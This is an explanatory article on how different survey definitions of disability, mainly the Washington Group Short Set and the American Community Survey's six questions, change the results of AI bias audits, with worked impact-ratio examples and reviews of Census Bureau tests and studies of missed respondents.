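# Using Survey Measures of Disability in AI Bias Audits

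## Why does an AI bias audit need a definition of disability?

An AI bias audit compares how an artificial intelligence system treats different groups of people, or how well it works for them. Auditors most often compare groups by sex and by race or ethnicity. Some also compare disabled people with everyone else, which requires a rule for deciding who counts as disabled. No single rule is generally accepted. Census and survey researchers have counted disabled people for decades using short sets of questions they developed, mostly about difficulty with seeing, hearing, walking and similar activities. An auditor who uses one of these question sets also adopts its definition of disability, and that choice can change the audit's result even when the system and its decisions stay the same.

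Some video-interview tools score job applicants partly on their eye movements. *To Reduce Disability Bias in Technology, Start With Disability Data* (Aboulafia, Bogen and Swenor, 2024), a report from the nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology, gives such tools as an example of how software can shut disabled people out of jobs. A tool may flag the unusual eye movement of a blind or low-vision applicant and remove that person from the pool. The figures that follow are invented, but the arithmetic is the same as in a real audit. Suppose that 1,000 people apply through such a tool and 588 advance to the next round. The application form asked "Do you have a disability?", and 60 people answered yes. The auditor also has answers to a longer questionnaire about everyday activities, in which 200 people, including all of those 60, reported at least some difficulty.

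| Who counts as disabled | Disabled applicants who advance | Other applicants who advance | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who say they have a disability | 24 of 60 (40%) | 564 of 940 (60%) | 0.67 |
| People who report at least some difficulty | 104 of 200 (52%) | 484 of 800 (60.5%) | 0.86 |

The first row suggests a serious problem and the second a modest one. The second gap is smaller because the 140 people identified only by the questionnaire advance at a rate of 57%, close to the rate for applicants with no difficulty. With a different tool, the added people might have the lowest rate, and the wider definition would then show the larger gap.

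### Selection rates and the four-fifths threshold

The percentages in the table are selection rates, meaning the share of each group's applicants whom the tool moves forward. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. These definitions come from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), which sets out how employers in New York City must have automated hiring tools audited each year. If a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample.

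The usual threshold for judging an impact ratio comes from the 1978 federal guidelines on employee selection. According to the text published by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), the US agency for workplace discrimination, a selection rate below four-fifths (0.8) of the highest group's rate is generally evidence of adverse impact, and a rate above four-fifths generally is not. The invented tool therefore fails under one definition of disability, with a ratio of 0.67, and passes under the other, with a ratio of 0.86.

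The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb. A smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers. In the city's worked example, 7 of the 17 applicants in one group advance, which gives an impact ratio of 0.789. If one more had advanced, the ratio would have been 0.90, above the 0.8 threshold. Groups such as blind applicants or applicants who stutter will often be about that size.

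Auditors who apply the 0.8 threshold to disability are borrowing it from federal guidelines that cover race, sex and ethnic group and expressly leave out the duties that the Rehabilitation Act imposes on disability. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the EEOC planned to rescind the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and effect from January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. If the guidelines were rescinded, the statute on which disparate impact claims rest would stay in force, and auditors could still use 0.8 as a benchmark.

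New York City's required audit covers sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of these, but not disability. However, the city's civil rights agency updated its disability guidelines in January 2026 to address how AI could disadvantage disabled workers, as Cullen (2026) reported in *AI, Telework Highlighted In NYC's New Disability Bias Manual*. Requiring an audit also doesn't guarantee much by itself. The state comptroller judged the city's enforcement of the audit law "ineffective" in December 2025, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

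Even so, two of the city's rules would matter if disability were added to its scheme. An auditor may leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, though the published summary must still give the group's size and selection rate. If a definition of disability identified only 19 people in a pool of 1,000, the auditor could drop the comparison. The department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers for employers, also rules out the use of inferred demographic data about applicants. If the same rule applied to disability, an auditor could not infer it from a résumé or a video, so someone would have to choose a question and ask applicants directly.

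### What the word "disabled" labels

Bias audits can examine systems other than hiring tools, and they can do more than compare decisions. Three kinds of evaluation matter for disability, and the word "disabled" refers to something different in each.

An outcome audit, as in the video-interview example, compares a system's decisions about real people across groups. In such an audit, "disabled" is a label in a person's record, usually taken from a form the person filled in for some other reason. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) draw on their experience of auditing under the New York law to list the decisions behind a published impact ratio. Someone has to choose the dataset, the demographic categories, how to collect them, and what counts as a good outcome for the applicant. Interview rates and hiring rates can give different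 results. Lam and colleagues want the audited company to justify these choices and the auditor to judge the justification. The definition of disability is another such choice, and it probably needs more justification than most, since employers have no standard category for disability as they do for sex and race.

A user test compares how well a system works for different groups of real users. In the Harvard Gazette's *Why AI fairness conversations must include disabled people*, Lawrence Weru, a Harvard researcher who stutters, described how the voice assistant Siri failed to understand his requests for directions when he stuttered. A user test could measure this problem by comparing, for example, the share of spoken requests that the assistant gets right for people who stutter and for people who do not. In a user test, "disabled" labels the user, and such a broad label may be of little help.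 If the disabled group consisted mostly of wheelchair users and people with low vision, the assistant could score well and still fail to understand people who stutter.

In a prompt test, the tester writes two versions of a message to a language model, identical except that one mentions a disability, and compares the replies. For example, the message might ask for career advice, with or without a sentence saying that the writer is deaf. The test involves no disabled people, only text that the tester labels "disabled". It can show that a model's replies convey lower expectations or become patronizing when a message includes the word "deaf", but not whether deaf people find the product usable, or what happens to the many disabled people who never mention their disability to it. The tester still has to define disability when choosing which conditions to mention and how to word them, but can't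 use survey questions to classify the messages, because those questions need a person to answer them.

### Four definitions of disability, and the ICF

The word "disability" has several established meanings, even when it describes real people. Aboulafia and colleagues distinguish medical, social, legal and identity definitions, and attribute much of the trouble with disability data to collectors using one definition where another would fit better.

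Under the medical definition, disability is a limitation in the individual that doctors diagnose and, ideally, cure. An auditor who followed this definition would look for diagnoses, which have the advantage of being verifiable. But a person who cannot afford a doctor has no diagnosis, and a diagnosis gives little idea of how someone will fare in a video interview.

The social definition places the cause of disability outside the person. Differences in people's bodies and minds become disadvantages because of how others have arranged buildings, workplaces and institutions, and the remedy is to change those arrangements. This definition suits a bias audit well, because a tool that scores eye movement is a clear example of a bad arrangement. But it is harder to record as a yes or no answer for each person, since the same person may be at a disadvantage with one employer's tool and not with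 another's.

Legal definitions of disability vary with the purpose of each law. The Americans with Disabilities Act protects people with an impairment that substantially limits a major life activity, people with a record of such an impairment, and people regarded as having one. The Social Security Administration, which pays disability benefits, counts only people whose condition prevents them from doing substantial work and is expected to last at least a year or end in death. Few job applicants would meet the Social Security definition, so an auditor who used it would have almost no disabled applicants to compare with the others.

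Under the identity definition, people are disabled if they consider themselves disabled. This definition requires no doctor's assessment and treats disability as a demographic trait like ethnicity. But many people with impairments do not call themselves disabled. Aboulafia and colleagues cite a survey in which 64% of adults had a health condition or impairment and only 12% identified as a person with a disability. Not all of that gap is error, since many health conditions, such as well-controlled high blood pressure, are not disabling. Some of it surely comes from stigma and from fear of discrimination, which Aboulafia and colleagues expect to affect people filling in job applications. In the invented example, the smaller group was the one identified through a job application form.

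The World Health Organization tried to combine the medical and social views in its International Classification of Functioning, Disability and Health (ICF), which its member states endorsed in 2001. The ICF describes functioning at the level of the body, of activities such as reading or walking, and of participation in areas of life such as work. Disability covers problems at any of these levels, and results from the interaction between a health condition and the person's circumstances, including equipment, services and other people's attitudes. If two people have the same eye condition, and one applies for a job by telephone while the other is assessed by an AI system that tracks gaze, the second may lose the chance of a job because of the condition. In the ICF's terms, the AI system is part of the environment that produces the disability.

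Large surveys cannot measure each person's environment, so they use a simpler measure of disability. Mont, Madans and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing Disability Data To Improve Disability Research And Policy*, define disability much as the ICF does, as the result of difficulties in functioning interacting with barriers in the environment. To count disabled people, however, they use questions about the difficulties alone, and treat anyone with a functional limitation (difficulty in doing a basic activity, whatever its medical cause) as at risk of exclusion. Because difficulty comes in degrees, counting also requires a cut-off, the level of reported difficulty from which a person counts as disabled. Mont and colleagues hold that the right cut-off depends on the purpose, and that it should be lowest for civil rights law, higher for deciding who would benefit from services, and higher still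 for finding people who cannot live without them.

The choice of cut-off has large effects. When the US Census Bureau proposed new questions with a stricter cut-off, critics calculated that the official number of disabled Americans would fall by nearly 40%, and the bureau dropped the plan. A bias audit looks most like the civil rights case, which is a reason to use a low cut-off and include a wide group. But in the invented example, using a wide group hid the problem. An auditor who wants to protect everyone a tool might harm, and also detect harm that falls on a few of them, will probably need more than one cut-off.

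### Checking one definition against another

Survey researchers use standard terms to describe how well a short measure of disability works. Sensitivity is the share of disabled people it classifies as disabled, and specificity is the share of non-disabled people it classifies as non-disabled. Calculating either requires a reference measure, which is a fuller measure of disability that the researchers treat as correct for the comparison. Misclassification occurs when the short measure puts a person in the wrong group.

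If the longer questionnaire is the reference measure in the invented applicant pool, the single question on the form identifies 60 of 200 disabled people, a sensitivity of 30%. None of the other 800 people answered yes to it, so its specificity is 100%. If the auditor instead uses people's own view of themselves as the reference, the questionnaire identifies all 60 disabled people, a sensitivity of 100%. But it also identifies 140 of the 940 people who do not consider themselves disabled, so its specificity is 85%. The figures differ even though the answers are the same, because sensitivity and specificity describe how far two measures agree. They describe accuracy only if one of the two has already been accepted as the better definition of disability.

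### When the data are missing or wrong

Many auditors have no measure of disability. Aboulafia and colleagues argue that the lack of disability data leaves auditing "minimally useful" as a remedy for biased systems. They describe three types of faulty dataset. A non-inclusive dataset almost certainly includes disabled people but has no label to identify them. An underinclusive dataset has some disability data, but too little, either because the collectors reached too few disabled people (surveys often skip group homes and prisons) or because they do not know which of the people they reached are disabled. An inaccurate dataset has wrong information about disability or about something else, such as whether an applicant got an interview.

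The argument is hard to dispute for non-inclusive data, because without a disability label an audit can't calculate a selection rate for disabled applicants or an impact ratio. The argument is weaker for underinclusive data, which Aboulafia and colleagues concede may be preferable to none. In the invented example, the single question still revealed the larger gap even though it missed 70% of the people with some difficulty. An incomplete count can mislead, depending on how the people it misses fare with the tool, but Aboulafia and colleagues offer no worked audit to show how often this happens.

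Auditors can also find some barriers without counting anyone. Lam and colleagues require a risk assessment alongside the impact ratios, and an assessor who learns that a tool scores eye movement can foresee problems for blind applicants before any apply. This may be the quickest way to get a bad feature removed, but it does not show how many people the feature has already excluded. Aboulafia and colleagues point out that without data it is hard to tell whether a fix has worked.

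## How do the standard survey questions decide who is disabled?

Disability surveys mostly use one of two sets of six questions about everyday activities. The Washington Group Short Set (WG-SS) is the international standard, and the six yes-or-no questions of the American Community Survey (ACS-6) produce the official US figures. The two sets cover nearly the same activities, but in a Census Bureau test, the ACS-6 classified 13.9% of Americans as disabled, while a version of the WG-SS classified 8.1%.

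### The Washington Group Short Set

In June 2001, participants in a United Nations seminar concluded that data on disability were scarce and often poor, and that figures could not be compared even between rich countries. The UN Statistical Commission then set up the Washington Group on Disability Statistics, which consists mainly of national statistical offices. *Measuring disability and monitoring the UN Convention* (Madans, Loeb and Altman, 2011) reports that the group wanted to find out whether disabled people go to school, hold jobs and take part in family and civic life as much as other people do. It needed questions that would identify people at risk of restricted participation, meaning exclusion from such activities, and that would identify similar people in every country.

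The group chose to ask about basic actions, such as seeing and walking, rather than whether a health problem limits what people do. Madans and colleagues considered questions about such limits hard to ask in a way that gives comparable answers across countries. With answers about basic actions, analysts can compare, for example, the employment rates of people with and without difficulty in these actions. An outcome audit makes the same comparison using a system's decisions instead of employment. Asking about basic actions also avoids a circular result. If the definition of disability included being excluded from work, disabled people would have lower employment whatever employers did.

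The Washington Group endorsed the WG-SS in 2006, after tests in the United States and fifteen other countries. By its own count, more than 90 countries have since used the questions in a census or survey. The questions cover six areas of functioning, called domains: seeing, hearing, walking, remembering or concentrating, self-care, and communicating. The interviewer first explains that the questions are about difficulties caused by a health problem. Each question has four possible answers: "no difficulty", "some difficulty", "a lot of difficulty" and "cannot do at all".

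The group recommends a cut-off of "a lot of difficulty" in at least one domain for international comparisons. Milder difficulties do not add up, so a person who reports some difficulty in all six domains does not count as disabled. Madans and colleagues point out that the same answers can support several estimates of how common disability is. The US National Center for Health Statistics, which houses the group's secretariat, also reports on everyone with at least "some difficulty". It describes them as people with functional limitations and uses the word "disability" only for those who meet the recommended cut-off.

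The Washington Group on Disability Statistics, in its guide *The Washington Group Short Set on Functioning (WG-SS)* (2020), tells survey organizations not to use the word "disability" in the questionnaire or when training interviewers, because people understand the word differently and in some cultures it carries shame. The group also rejects asking "Do you have a disability?" first and putting the other questions only to people who say yes, because many people with functional difficulties say no. The application form in the invented hiring example used that question. According to the group, every attempt to find one or two questions that identify everyone of interest has failed.

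The Washington Group allows a shorter version where space is very tight, without the questions on self-care and communicating. In a 2013 US survey, dropping them barely changed the share of adults counted as disabled, which fell from 9.5% to 9.3%. But the remaining four questions identified only 78% of the people with communication difficulties. Someone using the shorter version to audit a voice assistant would miss about a fifth of the people who matter most to the audit, and could not tell which of the people it did identify have trouble being understood.

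The questions set no minimum duration for a difficulty. The group found that people with a broken leg usually answer based on their normal state and report no difficulty walking. Some do report difficulty, and the group is content to include them because they are also at risk of exclusion until they recover.

### The ACS-6, item by item

US federal agencies developed the ACS-6 at about the same time, after users of the 2000 census complained about its disability questions. The American Community Survey (ACS), the Census Bureau's largest household survey, has used the set since 2008. The survey is the main source of disability figures for states and counties. A person who answers yes to any of the six questions counts as disabled.

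| Domain | WG-SS (four answers) | ACS-6 (yes or no) |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | Difficulty seeing, even if wearing glasses | Blind, or serious difficulty seeing even when wearing glasses |
| Hearing | Difficulty hearing, even if using a hearing aid | Deaf, or serious difficulty hearing |
| Walking | Difficulty walking or climbing steps | Serious difficulty walking or climbing stairs |
| Remembering or concentrating | Difficulty remembering or concentrating | Serious difficulty concentrating, remembering or making decisions, because of a physical, mental or emotional condition |
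| Self-care | Difficulty with self-care, such as washing all over or dressing | Difficulty dressing or bathing |
| Communicating | Difficulty understanding others or being understood, in the person's usual language | No question |
| Independent living | No question | Difficulty doing errands alone, such as shopping or visiting a doctor, because of a physical, mental or emotional condition |

The different answer choices matter more than the different sixth question. According to the Census Bureau's *2022 American Community Survey Content Test Evaluation Report* (Steinweg, Young and colleagues, 2023), some of the officials who designed the ACS-6 wanted graded answers, but the paper form had too little room, so the designers added the word "serious" to four of the questions. Each respondent sets the cut-off by deciding what "serious" means, and an analyst who later wants a wider or narrower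 group cannot recover it from the answers. With the WG-SS, the analyst can choose the cut-off after collecting the data.

Respondents interpret "serious" differently. Between August 2019 and February 2020, the National Center for Health Statistics interviewed 43 people about how they chose their answers. Some people with minor difficulties said yes to the ACS-style questions, and others with similar difficulties said no. People who chose "a lot of difficulty" on the WG-SS-style questions were more alike, describing frequent difficulty in many settings.

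"Some difficulty", however, is a very mixed category. Young (2023), in *Census Bureau Evaluation of Proposed Changes to the ACS Disability Questions*, gives examples about walking from a later round of interviews. One person who chose it was recovering from foot surgery and expected to be fine. Another had a pinched nerve that was worse on some days than others. A third, aged over 60, could climb the stairs in six minutes but not in three. Across all activities in these interviews, the people who chose "some difficulty" ranged from those with outdated glasses prescriptions to those receiving disability benefits. An auditor who counts them all as disabled will include people whom an AI system is unlikely to treat differently, while an auditor who leaves them all out will exclude some who already qualify for disability benefits.

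### Scoring one respondent

Suppose a job applicant reports some difficulty concentrating, some difficulty walking and no other difficulty. Under the recommended WG-SS cut-off, she does not count as disabled, because neither answer reaches "a lot of difficulty". She counts as disabled if the cut-off is some difficulty in two domains. She also counts as disabled if the cut-off is any difficulty at all, the rule used to define the wider group of 200 applicants in the invented hiring example.

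Her answers do not settle how she would score on the ACS-6, which would depend on whether she considers either difficulty serious and whether she thinks a physical, mental or emotional condition causes her trouble concentrating. The best guide is a US health survey that asked the same people both sets of questions in 2011 and 2012. Steinweg and colleagues report the results for the five domains that the two sets share. In the "some difficulty" group, 63% of people answered no to all the ACS questions in those domains, so she would probably not count as disabled. But that figure is an average, and a person with two difficulties may be more likely to answer yes to at least one question. The comparison also left out the errands question, to which she might answer yes.

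In an audit, the two-domain rule includes this applicant, whose difficulties might combine to make a long assessment at a testing center hard for her, and leaves out someone whose only problem is an old pair of glasses. But it also leaves out a person who has some difficulty hearing and no other difficulty, even though an audio-only interview could easily put that person at a disadvantage. If a tool relies heavily on one ability, the answer in that domain is probably more useful than the number of domains affected.

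### The longer Washington Group sets

If anxiety causes the applicant's trouble concentrating, the WG-SS records the trouble but not the anxiety. An applicant whose anxiety affects video interviews, but not concentration or any other activity on the list, would have nothing to report. The Washington Group has longer question sets that cover more kinds of difficulty. According to Madans and colleagues, these were the group's second priority from the start. They describe the longer sets as meant for surveys that have room for more questions than a census, and as designed to connect with the short set.

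The Short Set Enhanced has twelve questions. Six are those of the WG-SS. Two cover upper-body function: lifting a two-liter bottle from waist to eye level, and using the hands and fingers, for example to pick up small objects. The other four cover anxiety and depression, including how often the person has these feelings and how strong they were the last time. Because these four questions are not about difficulty with an activity, they need a different cut-off. Under the recommended one, people count as disabled if they have the feelings every day and describe their level as "a lot".

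The Extended Set has more than 30 questions, which add pain and fatigue and cover the original domains in more detail. For example, a question about whether the person wears glasses comes first, and the wording of the question about seeing depends on the answer.

Several of these additions are clearly relevant to AI systems. Limited use of the hands can slow a person in a timed typing test, fatigue can lower a score toward the end of a long assessment, and anxiety can change the voice and facial expressions that some interview tools analyze. But longer questionnaires take more time, and applicants may be reluctant to tell an employer about depression. The Extended Set is therefore more realistic for a user test with paid volunteers than for a job application form.

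### The Census Bureau's test

In 2018 the National Center for Health Statistics proposed that the ACS replace its six questions with the WG-SS. The Census Bureau tested the change between September and December 2022. It divided a national sample of about 120,000 addresses into three equal groups. One group received the existing questions, another received the proposed ones, and the third was used to test a different part of the survey. The proposed version had seven questions, the six from the WG-SS and the errands question, which the bureau kept from the ACS-6. The results reported by Steinweg and colleagues are therefore close, but not identical, to what the WG-SS would give by itself.

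| Percentage counted as disabled | ACS-6 | Proposed questions, "a lot of difficulty" or more | Proposed questions, "some difficulty" or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Any domain** | **13.9** | **8.1** | **31.7** |
| Seeing | 2.6 | 1.7 | 16.3 |
| Hearing | 4.0 | 1.7 | 11.7 |
| Walking | 7.4 | 4.3 | 16.0 |
| Remembering or concentrating | 5.2 | 2.3 | 15.3 |
| Self-care | 2.5 | 1.4 | 5.7 |
| Communicating | not asked | 0.9 | 5.5 |
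| Independent living | 5.9 | 3.4 | 9.6 |

The 8.1% and the 31.7% come from the same people's answers. The difference, almost a quarter of the population, consists of people who reported some difficulty but never "a lot". Neither cut-off reproduces the ACS-6 figure, and local figures come from the ACS. An auditor checking whether disabled people are underrepresented among a company's applicants, compared with the local population, would therefore have to ask the ACS questions.

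The choice of questions matters even more among younger adults, who make up much of the workforce. According to Young, 8.3% of people aged 25 to 39 counted as disabled under the ACS-6, 3.8% under the WG-SS at its recommended cut-off, and 21.4% under the WG-SS when it included anyone reporting some difficulty. In a pool of 1,000 applicants who resembled the general population of that age, 83, 38 or 214 would count as disabled. Groups defined by a single type of disability are smaller still. At the recommended cut-off, only 1.7% of the whole population had a hearing disability, and New York City's rules let an auditor leave groups below 2% out of the impact ratios.

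The test could not show which figure was right, because there is no agreed true figure. The bureau decided in advance to judge the questions mainly by how consistently people answered them and how often people skipped them. To check consistency, interviewers telephoned households two to five weeks later and repeated the questions. About a third of eligible households completed the second interview.

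The bureau used two measures of consistency. The gross difference rate is the share of people whose classification changed between the interviews. It tends to be low when few people count as disabled, since few people can then move out of the group. The index of inconsistency corrects for this. In simplified form it is

index = 100 × *g* / [*p*₁(1 − *p*₂) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₁)]

where *g* is the gross difference rate, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares who counted as disabled in the first and second interviews. The bottom line gives the rate of change to expect if people's second answers had nothing to do with their first. An index of 0 means perfect consistency, and 100 means answers no more consistent than chance.

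The two measures can lead to different conclusions. For walking, 10.1% of people changed classification when some difficulty counted as a disability, compared with 5.9% under the ACS-6. These rates seem to favor the ACS-6 question, while the indexes, at 35.3 and 34.8, show no real difference. The wider cut-off also put far more people in the disabled group.

Across all the questions, fewer people changed classification at the recommended cut-off with the proposed questions than with the ACS-6, but every statistically significant difference in the index favored the ACS-6. A version of the index that used all four answers was worst for communicating, at 67.8, and best for walking, at 46.2. An auditor of speech technology should therefore be wary of relying on one answer to the communication question. The proposed questions also had about one percentage point more missing answers, and took a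 typical online respondent 79 seconds, compared with 57 for the ACS-6.

The bureau and an advisory group from other federal agencies concluded that the proposed questions had passed the test, partly because earlier studies had supported the WG-SS. The test itself gave little reason to prefer them. The case for changing the questions depended on the graded answers, comparability with other countries, and evidence that people who report "a lot of difficulty" are a more uniform group.

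### The dispute over the ACS questions

In October 2023 the Census Bureau formally proposed using the new questions starting in 2025, and its staff recommended "a lot of difficulty" as the main cut-off. In its report on the test the next month, the bureau acknowledged that the estimated share of disabled people would fall. WPR's *A controversial Census Bureau proposal could shrink the U.S. disability rate* (2023) reported that disability advocates worried the lower figures would make it harder to secure housing and health care. The National Council on Disability, a federal agency that reviews disability policy, also objected in a letter to the bureau that December, raising "substantive and procedural concerns" (NCD, 2023).

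The bureau received more than 12,000 comments on its plans for the ACS, which also covered topics such as health insurance and solar panels. Most expressed concern about the disability questions. Many people used a template written by advocates, but the disability rights organization DREDF reports that over 90% of the individually written comments also opposed the change.

The U.S. Census Bureau director's response, *Next Steps on the American Community Survey Disability Questions*, lists the main objections. Commenters wanted more say in the decision. They argued that neither the old questions nor the new ones covered every type of disability, and that excluding people with some difficulty would shrink the count and could affect funding. They also objected to the break in the data, which would have left small areas without new five-year figures until 2030.

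Some of these objections concern the cut-off more than the questions. The bureau could have adopted the graded answers and published figures at both cut-offs, as some commenters asked. That would have addressed much of the complaint about a shrinking count, but the bureau had committed only to the narrower figure and left the wider one for later analysis. Publishing both would not have fixed the break in the data or added the missing types of disability.

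Steinweg and colleagues also defend the narrow cut-off on more theoretical grounds. They note that it generally leaves out people whose impairments limit them less often, less severely or only in certain contexts, and suggest that this may fit the social definition of disability. For a bias audit, leaving these people out seems to be a reason against the narrow cut-off. An AI system is one of those contexts, and someone who manages well everywhere else may first meet a barrier when using it.

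In February 2024 the bureau announced that it would keep the existing questions for 2025. That September it met with more than 100 people from disability organizations, research and government. Its director, Robert Santos, then promised that the questions would not change in 2025 or 2026, or after that without further consultation, according to Disability Scoop's *Census Hits Pause On Revising Disability Questions*. After the meeting, the Coalition on Human Needs noted in *Census Bureau updates on disability community stakeholders* that the bureau had still neither adopted nor ruled out the WG-SS. Scott Landes, a Syracuse University sociologist and one of the critics, told Disability Scoop he was concerned that the plan could return.

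In late 2026 the ACS-6 remains the official measure. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Anniversary of Americans with Disabilities Act* (2026) reports 45.8 million disabled Americans, or 13.7% of the civilian population living outside institutions. Keeping the same questions has preserved comparisons over time. The bureau's *Differences in Old-Age Disability Rates by Education Level* (2026) reports that disability rates among older adults fell in 2025. If the new questions had begun that year as planned, the bureau could not have told a real fall from an effect of the new wording.

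The director's promise not to change the questions lasts only through the 2026 survey, and the critics are dissatisfied with the existing questions too. The National Disability Rights Network's *Make It Count*, published in July 2026, reports the conclusions of a meeting of advocates and researchers, who found that the current questions do not fully reflect how people understand and experience disability. The network wants the bureau to work with disabled people to revise the questions before the 2030 census, so that the questions better capture what people can do and how they live. It also wants federal agencies to be required to consult disabled people before making major changes. It does not propose new wording, and its call for more detail may be hard to reconcile with its call for surveys that are easier to complete.

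Other federal surveys still use the WG-SS, including the National Health Interview Survey. The government plans to shrink that survey dramatically, according to ABC News' *Americans with disabilities worry about proposed changes to major national health survey* (2026). PBS News' *How proposed cuts to this major national health survey could disadvantage Americans* (2026) reported in October that some advocates and researchers warn the shorter version could classify up to a quarter of wheelchair users, and more than a third of blind or deaf people, as not disabled.

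## Whom do the survey questions miss?

In *Comparing Measures Of Functional Difficulty With Self-Identified Disability*, Hall, Kurth and colleagues (2022) put the ACS-6 and WG-SS questions to 2,164 Americans who said they had a disability. The ACS-6 missed 19.5% of them, and the WG-SS missed 43.1% at its recommended cut-off. Both sets were worst at identifying people with mental or chronic illness. Most of the people the WG-SS missed had reported "some difficulty", one step below the cut-off.

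Whether missing these people counts as an error depends on the reference measure. The studies use different ones, including people's own statements, having a condition that limits their activities, using a wheelchair or cane, having a doctor's certificate, and the results of a hearing test.

Many of the researchers also took sides in the dispute over the census questions. Landes, who opposed the Census Bureau's plan, and Jean Hall of the University of Kansas wrote or co-wrote most of the critical studies. Jennifer Madans, a founding member of the Washington Group, co-wrote the main study that presents the WG-SS more favorably, although the two sides differ more in their conclusions than in their results.

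### People who say they have a disability

Hall and her co-authors ran their survey online between October 2019 and January 2020. They recruited adults aged 18 to 64 through more than 70 disability organizations, conferences and meetings, and through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small tasks for pay. A screening question asked whether the person had a physical or mental condition, impairment or disability that affected daily activities or required special equipment. Only people who said yes continued. They answered both question sets and chose one of seven categories for their main condition. A question set missed a person if it did not count them as having a disability.

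| Main condition | People | Missed by ACS-6 | Missed by WG-SS, "a lot of difficulty" or more | Missed by WG-SS, "some difficulty" or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical or mobility | 589 | 12.1% | 26.3% | 1.4% |
| Mental illness | 572 | 22.7% | 58.7% | 7.5% |
| Chronic illness | 526 | 31.6% | 53.4% | 7.2% |
| Neurological | 235 | 14.0% | 37.0% | 1.3% |
| Sensory | 93 | 3.2% | 24.7% | 1.1% |
| Developmental | 86 | 11.6% | 34.9% | 2.3% |
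| Intellectual or cognitive | 63 | 12.7% | 33.3% | 3.2% |
| **All** | **2,164** | **19.5%** | **43.1%** | **4.4%** |

Few of these people had short-term injuries, since 98.9% reported a health condition that had lasted, or would last, at least a year. The questions missed some people who wrote that they had schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, congestive heart failure or multiple sclerosis.

The questions can also count someone as disabled but miss their type of disability, which matters to an auditor who reports results by type. Among the 589 people whose main disability was physical, 22% answered no to the ACS-6 question about walking. About 12% answered no to all six questions, so the other 10% counted as disabled only because they reported a different difficulty. Hall and colleagues call such cases partial false negatives and put the figure at 22%, but their table shows that this includes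 the people who answered no to all six questions. Some of the 10% may have answered correctly, because a physical disability can affect the arms or hands without affecting walking.

The overall miss rates depend heavily on who took part. The sample was more educated and more female than disabled American adults in general, and it probably left out many people with severe intellectual disabilities or without reliable internet access. Half the participants had a mental or chronic illness as their main condition, and both question sets miss these two groups most often. A sample with more blind people and wheelchair users would have had lower overall miss rates, so the rates for each type of condition are more useful to an auditor.

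The study also measured only sensitivity, not specificity. Everyone in it had said yes to the screening question, so it could not detect people wrongly counted as disabled. The 4.4% miss rate for "some difficulty" is low, but the same cut-off counted almost a third of the population as disabled in the Census Bureau's test. The screening question also could not miss anyone in the study, because saying yes to it was a condition of being included. Hall and her co-authors recommend adding that question to federal surveys, followed by questions about the condition and how long it has lasted, but their data cannot show how many people with serious difficulties would say no to it.

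Not all of their evidence comes from volunteers. They also cite an earlier study by Catherine Ipsen, one of the co-authors, of more than 2,000 teenagers who qualified for federal disability assistance. That study compared the teenagers' ACS-6 answers with the government's decision that they were disabled. More than a quarter of those with psychiatric disabilities, and 20% of those with developmental disabilities, answered no to all the ACS-6 questions.

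### Eight conditions in a national survey

*Comparative performance of disability measures* (Landes, Hall and colleagues, 2025) avoided the recruitment problem by using the National Health Interview Survey, which draws a nationally representative sample. Interviewers asked adults whether they were limited in activities such as work, walking or looking after themselves. People who said yes then chose the causes from a list of 35 conditions. Landes and colleagues selected eight causes that the government's website on the Americans with Disabilities Act clearly identifies as disabilities. They checked how many people who chose each one counted as disabled under the ACS-6 (2010 to 2017) or the WG-SS at its recommended cut-off (2011 to 2018).

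| Condition that limits the person's activities | Counted by ACS-6 | Counted by WG-SS |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing problem | 94.4% | 67.5% |
| Vision problem | 91.4% | 65.5% |
| Intellectual disability | 88.9% | 50.9% |
| Other developmental problem, such as cerebral palsy | 83.0% | 51.9% |
| Birth defect | 82.5% | 50.8% |
| Diabetes | 80.9% | 46.2% |
| Depression, anxiety or emotional problem | 80.3% | 46.1% |
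| Cancer | 74.3% | 46.7% |

Both sets of questions did best with hearing and vision, which they ask about by name. For every condition, the ACS-6 counted a larger share of people, by 26 to 38 percentage points. The groups were fairly large, ranging from 283 people to 6,326 (those with depression, anxiety or emotional problems who answered the ACS-6).

Everyone in the table had already reported a limited activity, so the table excludes people whose diabetes or cancer does not affect what they do. This makes the missed cases harder to dismiss, but it may also favor the ACS-6. Like the ACS-6 and unlike the WG-SS, the questions used to select the sample covered everyday tasks such as errands, so some of the ACS-6's advantage probably comes from its similarity to the reference measure.

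The study's other weaknesses matter less. Respondents reported their own conditions, so a person who never mentioned depression to the interviewer would not appear in the depression row. Landes and his co-authors did not weight the answers to match the population, so the percentages describe the people interviewed, not all Americans with these conditions. For most of the period, the two columns also describe different people, but some respondents answered both question sets in 2011 and 2012, and their results were similar.

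### Serious mental illness

Supporters of the WG-SS say it is better at finding people with more severe disabilities. *Undercounts of people with serious mental illness* (Hall, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) tested this by returning to the Kansas online survey and selecting 263 people who had written that they had major depression, bipolar disorder, schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder. The researchers looked at the three questions that the Washington Group mainly expects to identify people with mental health disabilities.

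Only 34% of the group reported "a lot of difficulty" remembering or concentrating. 11% reported at least that much difficulty with self-care, and 3% with communicating. Together, the three questions missed 58.2% of the group. The 2022 study found almost the same figure, 58.7%, for people with any mental illness as their main condition, so Hall and her co-authors suggest that the WG-SS may be no better at finding severe cases.

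The comparison does not quite support that conclusion, because the later study's 58.2% comes from three questions and the earlier study's 58.7% comes from all six. Someone with bipolar disorder who also has a lot of difficulty walking counts as missed in the later study but would not have in the earlier one. If the researchers had used all six questions for the 263 people, the miss rate would probably have been lower. As they acknowledge, a diagnosis is also an imperfect sign of severity, since not everyone with one of these illnesses would generally be considered disabled.

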